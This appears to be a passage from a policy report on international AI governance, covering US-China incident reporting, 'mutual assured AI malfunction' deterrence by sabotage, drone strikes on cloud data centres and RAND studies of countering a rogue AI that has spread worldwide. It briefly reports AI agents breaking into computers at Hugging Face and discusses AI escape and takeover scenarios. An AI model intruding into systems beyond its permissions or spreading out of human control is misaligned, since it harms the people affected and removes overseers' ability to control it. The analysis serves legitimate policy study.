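Satellites are easier to count than data centres on land because other countries can see launches and track what reaches orbit. The power from a satellite's solar panels also limits how much computing it can do. But satellites are harder to inspect, because inspectors would have to do their work before launch and afterwards trust whatever monitoring equipment they had installed. For now, slow links between satellites make orbit an unattractive place for a large training run that breaks a halt.

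### What have the United States and China agreed?

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government uses "AI".

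Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He suggested including cases in which an AI agent breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

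US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

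None of this limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China also objects to the new US rule on renting chips abroad. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

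Scher and colleagues propose starting a treaty with transparency and confidence-building, so inspections would not have to come first. An incident channel would fit that early stage. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states may restrain each other without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has five steps:

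1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They have several ways to do so. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and in the last resort attack the data centre physically.
4. Large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to defend, so at least one of these methods would probably work.
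5. Each state knows this, so it does not try to dominate in the first place.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this strategy they threaten to act before a rival finishes its AI project. They would therefore have to time their action well, and critics doubt that anyone could. AI improves gradually, and a training run meant to win military dominance may look the same from outside as one for a better chatbot. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance what they would treat as a threat and how they would respond. They also suggest that AI-assisted inspections could one day confirm that a project is within agreed limits without revealing its secrets.

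Escalation is a second danger. A government whose power station fails after a cyberattack may think that a war has begun. To limit this danger, states following the strategy would make the steps of escalation clear, rely on cyberattacks where possible and build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce deaths, but a nuclear-armed state might still retaliate for an attack on a campus worth tens of billions of dollars.

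A state could also bury its data centres or spread them out. Defenders of the strategy can reply that a buried gigawatt site would take years to build and would still need power and cooling from outside, so rivals would have time to notice and object. That argument is weaker for a dozen small sites, and weaker still if new algorithms greatly reduce the computing needed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine deterrence with controls on chips and model weights. These controls would help against terrorists and small states but less against a country that makes its own chips.

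Deterrence requires much of the same information as verifying a treaty. A state that cannot tell how a rival is using its chips might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Better verification would therefore make sabotage less likely to start a war by mistake, and might make sabotage unnecessary.

### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. It divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails, but two of the three zones in the Emirates failed. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and warned that recovery would take a long time.

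The strikes show that weapons far cheaper than a data centre can put one out of action. But customers with copies of their data elsewhere could carry on, and an AI developer with a copy of its weights could do the same if it found enough chips. The strikes hit general cloud sites, so they are weaker evidence about a well-defended campus built for training.

### What if an AI has already spread?

Treaties and deterrence aim to stop a dangerous system before someone builds it. The research organisation RAND has studied what the United States could do if that failed. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants, acting as the president's security advisers, faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (2025) reports that many participants considered present capabilities insufficient.

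*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. All three are meant for a scenario in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the government.

| Option | Why it is costly or unreliable |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings may shield the computers, power grids would suffer enormous damage, and other countries could mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack |
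| Shutting down the global internet | The network has too many alternative routes and operators, and essential services depend on it |
| Releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue AI | Nobody knows whether they would work, and they could get out of control too |

The pulse could even help the AI if it did more damage to the equipment people needed to fight back than to the equipment the AI used. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

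The study deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, so it is not evidence against them. Vermeer says such measures are probably a critical part of any response.
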